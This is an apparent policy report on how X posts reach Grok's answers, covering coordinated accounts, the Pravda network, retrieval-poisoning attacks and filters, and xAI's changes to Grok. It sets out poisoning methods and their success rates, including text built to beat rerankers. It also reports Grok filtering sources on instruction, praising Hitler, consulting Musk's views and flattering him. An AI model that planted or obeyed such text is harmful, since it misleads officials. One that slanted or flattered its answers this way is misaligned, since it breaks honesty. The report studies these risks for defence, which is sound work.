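In November 2025 X began showing on each profile the country or region where it believed the account was based. It placed @MAGANationX, which described itself as a "Patriot Voice for We The People", in Eastern Europe and @American in Pakistan. Michigan Public reported in *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) that Linvill and DiResta both thought the main motive for such accounts was money, since influencers can earn more if people think they are American.

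The labels were useful but often wrong about individuals. Three NBC journalists found that their labels showed places they had recently visited. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", but one of them seems to have belonged to a man who was in Gaza. He had studied in London, and X had labelled his account as connected through a British app store. Software that disguises a user's location can also make the label wrong, so X shows a warning on some accounts.

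Linvill therefore uses the labels as additional evidence about accounts already under suspicion. He and his colleagues had long suspected that Iran ran a group of accounts posing as British citizens interested in Scottish independence, and one of these now had a label for an Iranian version of the app. A later Clemson study, covered by The Jerusalem Post, found that accounts of this kind switched to pro-Iranian posts about the war in March 2026, on Instagram and Bluesky as well as X.

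Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the United States and mentioned American politics in their profiles. Half had location labels that matched the claim and half did not. The researchers chose that split, so it doesn't show how common false locations are. The mismatched accounts posted more misleading, scam-related and cryptocurrency content but leaned no further left or right than the others. After the labels appeared, their posting fell by 13.1% relative to the matched accounts. It fell by 29.2% for accounts with African labels and barely changed for those with European labels, some of which probably belong to Americans who have moved.

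Readers' engagement per post did not measurably change, perhaps because X puts the label on the profile and not next to each post. An assistant that fetches only posts would also miss the label.

### How researchers find coordination

Two people rarely write the same odd sentence, post the same ten links and repost the same obscure accounts within minutes of each other, again and again. Detection methods look for pairs of accounts that overlap more than chance would explain. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, did this with 4.5 million tweets from late 2023:

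1. They listed what each account had shared, separately for words, hashtags, links, images and the accounts it reposted.
2. They dropped items that fewer than five accounts had used, and accounts with fewer than five such items.
3. They scored how similar each pair of accounts was, giving rare items more weight than common ones.
4. They kept only the highest-scoring pairs, about one in 100,000, and treated accounts linked by those pairs as a group.

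This left 11 groups with 541 accounts, out of 1.5 million in the data. The researchers checked 191 of the groups' most amplified posts and found 12 that were misleading, all from three groups. Most of the other groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. So coordination doesn't prove that accounts are lying, and the accounts may belong to real people, but posts from one campaign still aren't independent.

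Error rates are hard to measure because nobody outside the campaigns has a full list of who took part. Elmas and colleagues could measure one step, the matching of images. When their method matched two images, it was right 98% of the time, but it found only 64% of exact duplicates, and 48% of duplicates once slightly altered copies were included. Ichikawa and colleagues checked their results against X's enforcement and found that X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts they flagged, compared with 22% of a sample of the Chinese-language accounts they had not flagged. That is encouraging, but X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts, and it may have looked for the same repeated text.

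When coordinated accounts are rare, many of the accounts that even a good detector flags are genuine. Suppose 100 accounts in 10,000 are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine accounts. It flags 90 coordinated accounts and 99 genuine ones, so an assistant that discarded every flagged account would remove more genuine accounts than coordinated ones.

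These methods also need a long history of posts from each account. A retrieved set of 44 posts may include only one from most of its authors, which is too little to reveal a pattern. An assistant could spot seven identical captions, but it would need to read much more of the feed than it normally does to find out whether accounts that post differently worded messages are working together.

Outside researchers now see less of this coordination too. Platforms used to share posts from the networks they removed with researchers, and between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Platforms can see logins and internet addresses, while outsiders can follow a campaign across several sites. The outsiders sometimes disagreed with the platform about who was behind a campaign. Twitter released the posts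 of the six midterm networks on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. DiResta calls the August 2026 announcement X's first public takedown in years, and X did not say how most of the 200,000 accounts were used. Researchers have also lost cheap access to posts beyond those from takedowns. Elmas and colleagues got their access through a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

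### Networks run by AI

Copied text is the easiest sign of coordination to detect, but language models let coordinated accounts avoid it by wording each post differently. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of networks of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Such a network could show an official forty posts that differ in voice and detail, and even stage some disagreement among them, so tests that look for identical text would miss the coordination.

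The article is both a report and a forecast, and it labels its account of the harm to democracy as conditional. The publicly documented uses are more modest. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts. They found them because some had posted the model's standard refusals by mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had disrupted two operations, linked to Russia and Iran, that used ChatGPT to invent journalists and run a fake think tank, as Sunil reported. In both cases AI made it easier to write as fake people. Neither is public proof of a network that plans and adapts by itself, though a careful network might leave no such proof.

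Later experiments test what such networks could do. *IO Factory* (2026) presents a system for simulating whole AI-run campaigns, so researchers can study them without running one on real people. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), AI agents read posts, voted on them and revised their opinions. When the agents saw a message equally often, spreading it across many sources had no reliable advantage over using one. If assistants behave the same way, many accounts are dangerous mainly because they fill more of the retrieved set, and less because the posts carry different names. But the agents were simulated, so the findings may not hold for a search assistant, let alone for people.

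It may also be possible to detect these accounts by how much their content changes. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared the 1,140 AI accounts from 2023 with the same number of human accounts. The two groups were similar in how they mixed posts, replies and reposts over time, but the AI accounts changed the content of their posts more. Accounts run by a newer model with a better memory might not show this difference.

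### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over whether propagandists have already reached chatbots concerns websites, so it applies more to an assistant's web search than to its search of X. Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 sites that republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people read them; The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported.

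A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had carried. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On a single day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to back a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

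All 34 citations came in replies to narrow questions. Fourteen were in replies to questions adapted from NewsGuard's, and 20 were in replies to the researchers' own questions, which closely followed stories found only on Pravda sites. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had found few other sources, and that deliberate seeding contributed little.

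The counts are persuasive evidence that an ordinary user would rarely meet this material. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because somebody who publishes millions of articles on subjects that nobody else covers will also be cited mainly on those subjects. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be causes. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially, and Lawfare argues that some of the chatbots' failures result from deliberate attempts to corrupt them.

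The products also differed widely, with Copilot producing nearly all the citations behind the 8% average. Copilot gave 80 answers to the ten narrow questions, so it must have cited Pravda in roughly 40% of them, though usually with some caution about the claim.

There is little later evidence. In a quick test published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers. The author called the test anecdotal, and by then the stories were so well known that fact-checks were available. Officials often have to ask about less well-known subjects. Some of the questions that led to Pravda were about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and an intelligence analyst could easily want a quick answer about those.

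## How planted text changes a retrieval system's answer

The Pravda studies counted how often chatbots cited the network, but nobody could check what the chatbots would have answered without its articles. In a laboratory, researchers can plant the text themselves and compare the answers with and without it. Retrieval poisoning means placing false or slanted text where a retrieval system will find it, in order to change the system's answers. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the poisoned system gives the answer the attacker wanted.

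For an attack to work, the search has to return the planted text, and the model then has to adopt its claim. The chance of success is therefore roughly

P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved).

If a planted post about the fuel depot has a 50% chance of reaching the retrieved set, and the model repeats its claim 40% of the time when it does, the attack works 20% of the time. This is only approximate, because adoption also depends on how many planted posts arrive together. A fuller version is

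P(success) = Σ P(*m*) × *a*(*m*),

where P(*m*) is the chance that exactly *m* planted posts reach the retrieved set, and *a*(*m*) is the chance that the model then gives the attacker's answer.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker needs both parts. For each of 100 factual questions, they planted five texts in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. The search returned five texts per question. The attacker knew the questions but could not see the collection, the search engine or the language model, Google's PaLM 2.

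| What each planted text contained | Planted share of the retrieved set | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Only a false answer with supporting detail | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On a collection of 8.8 million web texts, the full attack succeeded 91% of the time. Five planted texts were enough because the model read only five texts per question, and the planted ones could take every place. When Zou and colleagues had the search return more than five, the success rate fell because all the additional texts were genuine. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer in the retrieved set.

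### Attacks since PoisonedRAG

Later researchers have tried to make these attacks work with fewer texts, against better-built systems, or without knowing the exact question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants a single document per question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that use a reranker, a second model that compares the question closely with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers attacks that steer opinion, such as Topic-FlipRAG, which tries to shift the stance of answers across a topic.

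| Attack | Collection | Model that answered | What the attacker knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues, five texts per question | 2.7 million Wikipedia texts | PaLM 2 | The question | 97% success |
| Lu and colleagues, one text per question | Between 115 and 9,139 genuine passages | Four small open models | The question | 61% to 91% success |
| Yang and colleagues, five texts per question | Wikipedia texts from the same benchmark Zou used | Llama 3 8B, with a reranker | The question | 63% success |
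| The same, with small changes to the spelling | The same | The same | The question and the reranker | 72% success |
| Topic-FlipRAG, as Xu and colleagues report it | Texts on controversial subjects | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | The topic, but not the exact questions | Scores of 0.49 and 0.48 for the shift in stance |

These results can't be ranked against each other. The opinion scores aren't success rates, and Xu and colleagues warn that the headline figures in this field come from attackers with different budgets and access.

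The high success rates for a single planted document come from tests on tiny collections. For one set of 100 questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages, roughly one per question, and the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. For the set with about 90 genuine passages per question, it succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. The question sets differ in other ways too, but a planted document should succeed most often when it competes with very few genuine passages.

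The reranker study also found that adding a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 73% to 35%, even though the rerankers had been trained only on ordinary questions and passages. The success rate of one version of the attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks* fell from 86% to 3%. Yang and colleagues then designed planted text that rerankers would score highly, which brought the success rate back up to 72%, or 59% with a single planted document. Their system answered only 37% of the questions correctly even without an attack.

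Other ordinary processing can also weaken attacks. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve the effect of existing attacks, then presents a new attack built for realistic systems. According to *Cordon-MAS* (2026), Confundo's texts keep working after reranking and paraphrasing, and they can manipulate opinions as well as facts. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many attacks weaken when a system splits documents into short chunks before searching them, because the split breaks up the planted text. Splitting offers little protection on X, where most posts are already shorter than a chunk.

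An attacker also does not always need to fill the retrieved set with planted text. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checkers that outperformed earlier attacks when at least half of the retrieved passages were clean.

### How models weigh what they retrieve

When retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts how the evidence on this changed. In 2021, researchers swapped names in passages and found that models tended to rely on what they had learned in training. A 2024 study attributed that result to the crudeness of the swaps and found that models readily accepted contrary evidence if it was coherent. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that newer and stronger models may resist such evidence more, because they check retrieved claims against their training. This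 should help with a false claim about who wrote a famous novel, but it does little for a question about last night's fire, which happened after the model was trained.

The source named for a piece of information affects whether a model favours it over a conflicting one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed on one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 leaned towards accounts with more followers.

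That is mostly sensible, and close to what a cautious reader would do. But the sources were invented, so the models had no track record to judge and could respond only to a name, a type of source or a follower count. On X, the person running an account chooses its name. If Grok behaves like these models, it might give an account called "Port Fire Registry" more weight than harbourlight_77 even if its track record was no better, and anyone who hacked an account would also gain its follower count.

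Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79%. Most of the models answered more often than they declined, even though the tables contained too little information to settle the disagreement.

Repeating a planted claim has more effect when the wording varies. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six of the ten were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were filler.

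| What the model did | Six identical planted passages | Six differently worded planted passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the attacker's answer | 4% | 23% |
| Gave the correct answer | 16% | 19% |
| Declined to answer | 38% | 31% |
| Gave another answer | 41% | 27% |

The identical copies almost never produced the attacker's answer, but they still did damage. On a larger set of questions with no planted text, the same model was correct about 45% of the time. Some of the "other" answers may have been right in substance, because the scoring was strict, but the 4% attack success rate clearly understates the harm. Someone who only wants officials to be unsure who attacked the depot would count many of the failed attacks as successes.

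The order of passages can also affect the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting passages and found a consistent bias towards earlier passages. If an assistant receives posts in the order X ranks them, the ranking may influence both whether the model sees a post and how much weight it gives that post. Conflicting texts also make models less accurate in general. In one test in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), nine of 12 models lost more than 40% of their accuracy when the texts disagreed, although models trained to reason step by step usually did better.

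Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models favour pages that closely match the question, which suggests that the two halves of the formula are connected. A planted post that echoes the question is easier to retrieve and may also be more likely to change the answer. Many of the models in these experiments are small or well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages probably overstate how often planted text would change a current model's answer. The size of the overstatement is unknown, especially for events too recent to be covered by the model's training data.

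### Filtering out planted text

One defence is to filter out planted passages before the model reads them. Several filters are reported to detect them almost perfectly, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that many had been tested on planted text that was easy to spot. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the exact question, which genuine passages almost never do, and at least eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used planted text that did this. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still returned 93% of the texts, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

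Twelve of the 21 evaluations also didn't report how often the filter discarded genuine text at the setting its designers would use. Kumar and Sahaym measured this for their own versions of several filters. One part of a defence called TrustRAG discarded 24% of genuine passages, and a filter that looks for contradictions discarded 42%. On a feed, a filter might discard the only eyewitness account.

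Filters that look for near-duplicates have a different weakness. Lee and Kim tried one that compares the words in each pair of passages, and it caught every group of identical copies but no group of reworded ones. A filter that compares meanings caught more reworded groups but also flagged more honest text, because two witnesses who describe the same fire will write similar posts. At one setting, it caught 86% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of genuine pairs on the same subject. A looser setting caught 99% and wrongly flagged 12%.

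*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty. Its detector looks for words that strongly influence the answer and recur across several passages. At its most sensitive setting, the detector caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions, and on 39% of those where at least three genuine passages supported the same answer. The 39% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 17 questions. These false alarms occur because genuine passages that support the same answer can also share influential words.

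Combining filters makes planted text less likely to change the answer. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) used up to three filters with GPT-3.5, an old model, and cut attack success on three question sets from 67% to 3%, 87% to 14% and 64% to 4%. When the attacker reworded the planted text to avoid one of the filters, success on the first set was 32%. A slower filter, which compares each passage with the model's existing knowledge and keeps any it can't assess, reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. It would probably keep nearly every passage about breaking news.

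A system can also use provenance, the record of where a passage came from. This is the least developed area of defence. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attacks begin with planting text in the collection, while only four of 56 defences control what enters it or trace a bad answer back to a stored text. On X, only the company can control what enters the collection, but an agency can keep the account name and posting time of everything its assistant retrieves and restrict which accounts it searches.

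Provenance shows who posted a claim, but not whether it is true. The false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark built on social media and other user-written web text. Its defences include cleaning up hidden formatting and unusual characters, and requiring answers to cite their sources. These help, particularly against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to the model instead of a false claim. But a false post in plain English with a working link could pass both.

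### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence that several of these studies test, is designed on the assumption that some planted text will get through. The model answers from each passage separately, so a persuasive passage can't change how it reads the others. The system then combines the answers.

Suppose a search returns ten posts about the cause of the depot fire. Three are planted posts that blame a drone, and the other seven blame a burst pump. A system that chooses the majority answer will say that the pump caused the fire. If six of the ten posts are planted, it will say that a drone did.

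In the first hours after a fire, seven genuine posts are unlikely to agree on the cause. Two might blame a pump, two might blame lightning, and three might show flames without mentioning a cause. The drone then wins with three votes, against two each for the pump and lightning, although planted posts make up less than a third of the set. If the system picks the answer with the most votes, the attacker only has to outnumber the largest group of genuine posts that agree on an answer. The system could require an outright majority, but then it would often have no answer.

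Reading more posts helps only when most of the matching posts are genuine. If the search picks posts at random, the chance that more than half of the retrieved set is planted is:

| Planted share of all matching posts | Ten posts retrieved | Forty posts retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 17% | 7% |
| 60% | 63% | 87% |
| 80% | 97% | over 99.9% |

When a topic has few posts, the planted ones may already be the majority. The 50 coordinated accounts in the earlier example wrote 89% of the posts about the fire, so a vote would almost always favor their version. Counting one vote per independent origin would be better, but the system would first have to work out who copied whom.

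Formal guarantees have the same limit. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter can recover a clean set of passages if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted and the planted ones differ enough from the rest in a second model's internal representations. RobustRAG's guarantee also requires genuine evidence to outweigh planted evidence. Xu and colleagues report that, when this condition is met, the system is guaranteed to answer correctly on 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test, but on only 31% to 38% in a related test without the choices.

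In the reranker experiments, Yang and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered their attack's success rate only from 72% to 69%. About four of the five passages in the average retrieved set were planted, so the genuine ones were unlikely to win a vote. TrustRAG lowered the success rate to 48%. RobustRAG took about 15 seconds per question and TrustRAG about 10, compared with two seconds for the undefended system.

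Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that require combining two passages. For example, one post might contain the name of the ship at the north quay, and another might list its cargo. Munir and colleagues tested a simplified RobustRAG on such questions. At a strict setting, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time, but the system answered correctly only 5% of the time.

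### From the laboratory to X

The attack experiments in the table ran on fixed collections, whereas X is a live platform where other people post and the company removes accounts. Some differences make an attack on X harder. In most of the experiments the attacker knew the exact question, but Grok's search queries vary from run to run. X may remove the planted posts or rank them too low to matter. Genuine posts compete with them, and on a big story people quickly post corrections. Grok also reads more than five texts. Five planted posts would make up 11% of the 44 in SpaceXSI's sample usage report.

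Other differences help the attacker. The experiments assume that an outsider can add text to the collection. That is a strong assumption for an agency's private files, but anyone with an account can post on X. Posting costs very little, so an attacker can write hundreds of posts instead of five. When results are sorted by "Latest", a planted post does not have to be more relevant than older posts to rank above them. The attacker can also ask the public version of Grok about the subject and see which posts it cites, although a government edition may search differently.

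As a hypothetical example, if these differences leave a planted campaign with a 20% chance of reaching the retrieved set and a 25% chance of being adopted once there, the attack works 5% of the time, far below the laboratory rates. An attacker targeting one particular question would probably fail, but one who prepares posts for 200 questions that officials might ask could expect about ten false answers.

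The laboratory rates are probably much too high for a subject that many people post about. They are more plausible for an obscure subject, such as a skirmish near a remote village, where neither the model's training data nor other users' posts are likely to contradict the planted ones.

### The reported government tests of Grok

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (February 2026) cites people who had reviewed Grok in the government setting. They said recent testing showed it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", a problem of this general kind. The newspaper defined the term as what happens when "manipulated, biased or inaccurate data corrupts the underlying data sets".

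That definition fits training data better than it fits posts that a search returns. A model with corrupted training data could give false answers even with its search switched off, and deleting the bad source wouldn't repair it. A planted post can mislead an assistant only while the search can find it, so an agency could remove the danger by turning off X Search. The article also reports that the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok under the Biden administration, partly because the data used to train it was hard to track, which again points towards training data. Still, the newspaper's one-line definition may simplify what the reviewers tested, and they may have included retrieval.

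The tests are unpublished, and the people who described them are unnamed. There is no public information on how often Grok failed, which models it was compared with, or whether it could search X during the tests. "More susceptible" could mean it failed twice as often as the other models or only slightly more often. The report is a good reason to ask for the results, but it can't be used to estimate how often a planted post would change Grok's answer.

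Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. Josh Gruenbaum of the GSA said the agency takes AI safety seriously and rigorously evaluates frontier models, including xAI's. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. Neither statement, as quoted, addressed data poisoning. The Wall Street Journal also described a separate classified review from November 2024, in which the National Security Agency found "particular security concerns" with Grok that other models didn't share, though that phrase could cover many things besides poisoning.

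Senator Elizabeth Warren took up the finding in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 March (Senator Warren's office, 2026). She asked what safeguards protected Grok from data poisoning attacks that could compromise its outputs, and whether the department had given it the usual testing for defence purchases. She also asked him to summarise the concerns that the GSA and the National Security Agency had raised and explain how the department had tried to address each one. She set a deadline of 30 March, five months before Grok arrived on GenAI.mil.

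## What the platform's owner can change

Someone who plants posts on X has to get them past the platform's ranking and moderation, and then past any tendency Grok has to favor some sources over others. Musk's company controls all of these, so it can change the answer an official gets without planting anything. Owner influence means any change the feed's owner makes, deliberately or not, to what the feed shows or how the assistant uses it. This includes an engineer's mistake as well as an executive's order, because both can change the official's answer in the same way.

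The company has some controls on the platform and others in the assistant:

| Control | What the owner can do | What an outside user might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform: ranking | Move some kinds of posts up or down | Very little, since every post is still there for anyone who looks it up |
| Platform: moderation and account removal | Delete posts, suspend accounts or let them back | A dead link or an empty profile, if the user already knew about it |
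| Platform: price and terms of access | Charge more, return less or bar a type of customer | A bigger bill or a search that stops working, usually at once |
| Assistant: standing instructions | Tell the model how to treat a subject or a source | Sometimes a sudden change in tone |
| Assistant: training | Change what the model has learned | Different answers after a new version, with no way to trace the cause |
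| Assistant: source filters | Exclude certain sites or accounts | Missing citations, if the user knows what should be there |

The company puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation. It can rewrite them in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer.

### Why a slow change is hard to notice

Suppose an agency asks Grok the same question about a foreign ministry every Monday, and half of the 44 posts it retrieves are critical. Even if nothing changes, that share will vary by chance. If the posts are random draws, the typical difference between two Mondays is

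√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 44) ≈ 0.107,

or about 11 percentage points. If a ranking change cut the critical share to 10% overnight, somebody would notice. If it cut the share by one point a week, the share after twelve weeks would be 38%, a drop of 12 points, which is hardly more than the usual difference between two Mondays. An analyst who plotted all thirteen weeks might suspect a trend, but most officials don't keep such a record.

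Even an official who notices criticism falling on X can't tell why from that feed alone, because the ministry may simply have become more popular. If criticism has also fallen on a rival platform, opinion has probably changed, but if it has fallen only on X, something about X has changed, which could be the ranking or the people who post there.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented cases of owner influence are changes to Grok's instructions, because xAI confirmed them. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed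 the line as soon as people pointed it out.

This line in the prompt filtered Grok's sources. Grok could find an accurate article and leave it out of the answer, and the remaining citations would all look normal. Users discovered the filter only because xAI let them read the prompt.

On 14 May somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X, and the account began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement, which called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke the company's policies. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the change had bypassed xAI's review process, and the company didn't disclose who had made it.

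In early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. On 8 July the Grok account spent hours praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

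xAI apologised, and the following month its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, explained the incident in a letter to lawmakers that Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that an unintended update had reactivated old instructions, which made the account copy the tone and language of posts on X, including extremist ones. She called it "a bug, plain and simple" and said that it had not affected the underlying model or other services that used it.

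If Lim was right, an agency using the same model through another service would not have had the problem that day. But her explanation also means that a few old lines of text can make posts influence an answer much more, even with the same model. Some press accounts blamed the new "politically incorrect" instruction instead. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because only xAI knows exactly what the account was running.

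To measure the effect of xAI's instructions, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that a version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

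One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the prompt from May, but answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents when given the one from early July. Between the two prompts, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for telling a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

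The test isolates the effect of the instructions well, but it would not detect changes in training between versions. Most political survey questions also differ from questions about last night's events. Encouragingly, agencies may be able to buy a version without the public product's instructions, though they would still need to see which instructions their own edition has.

In at least one case Musk announced a change in advance. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. For most of the shifts that the Times measured, there is no such record of his intent.

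### Searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out the day after the Hitler posts, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (*Grok*, 2025) reproduced this on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, then answered "Israel". In another user's test, 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk's views (MacRumors, *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 2025). AFP saw similar behaviour when it asked whether humans should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

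Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, which called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and therefore treated Musk's opinion as relevant when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

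So the owner can influence what the system retrieves without anyone ordering it. The behaviour also depended on wording. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then made a table of both sides' arguments. When another user asked the original question, Grok looked up its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Officials usually ask about facts, which should set off this behaviour less often. But an official might naturally ask "What do you make of this ceasefire offer?", which is close to the kind of question that set it off.

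The new instruction did not stop Grok from flattering Musk. In November 2025 it told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, in posts that later disappeared, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (2025). Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok into praising him. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* pointed out that he didn't explain how seemingly simple questions could be adversarial.

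Musk's reply confirms that Grok gave flattering answers but doesn't establish why. Nobody has shown that xAI wanted them, and they embarrassed the company. Still, the answers give officials a reason to test how Grok responds to serious questions about Musk's businesses.

### A trial of X's ranking

The strongest evidence about the platform comes from a randomised trial, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, which gave about 268,500 posts per feed.

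| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The fall in posts from news organisations was the largest change in what people saw, and probably the most important for anyone who wants to know what happened. The political shift was smaller. Ranking added more conservative posts than liberal ones, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds.

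The ranked feed also changed opinions, but only among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before the trial. Those who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party loyalty didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the conservative activists people began following while the ranking was on and continued to follow after it was turned off.

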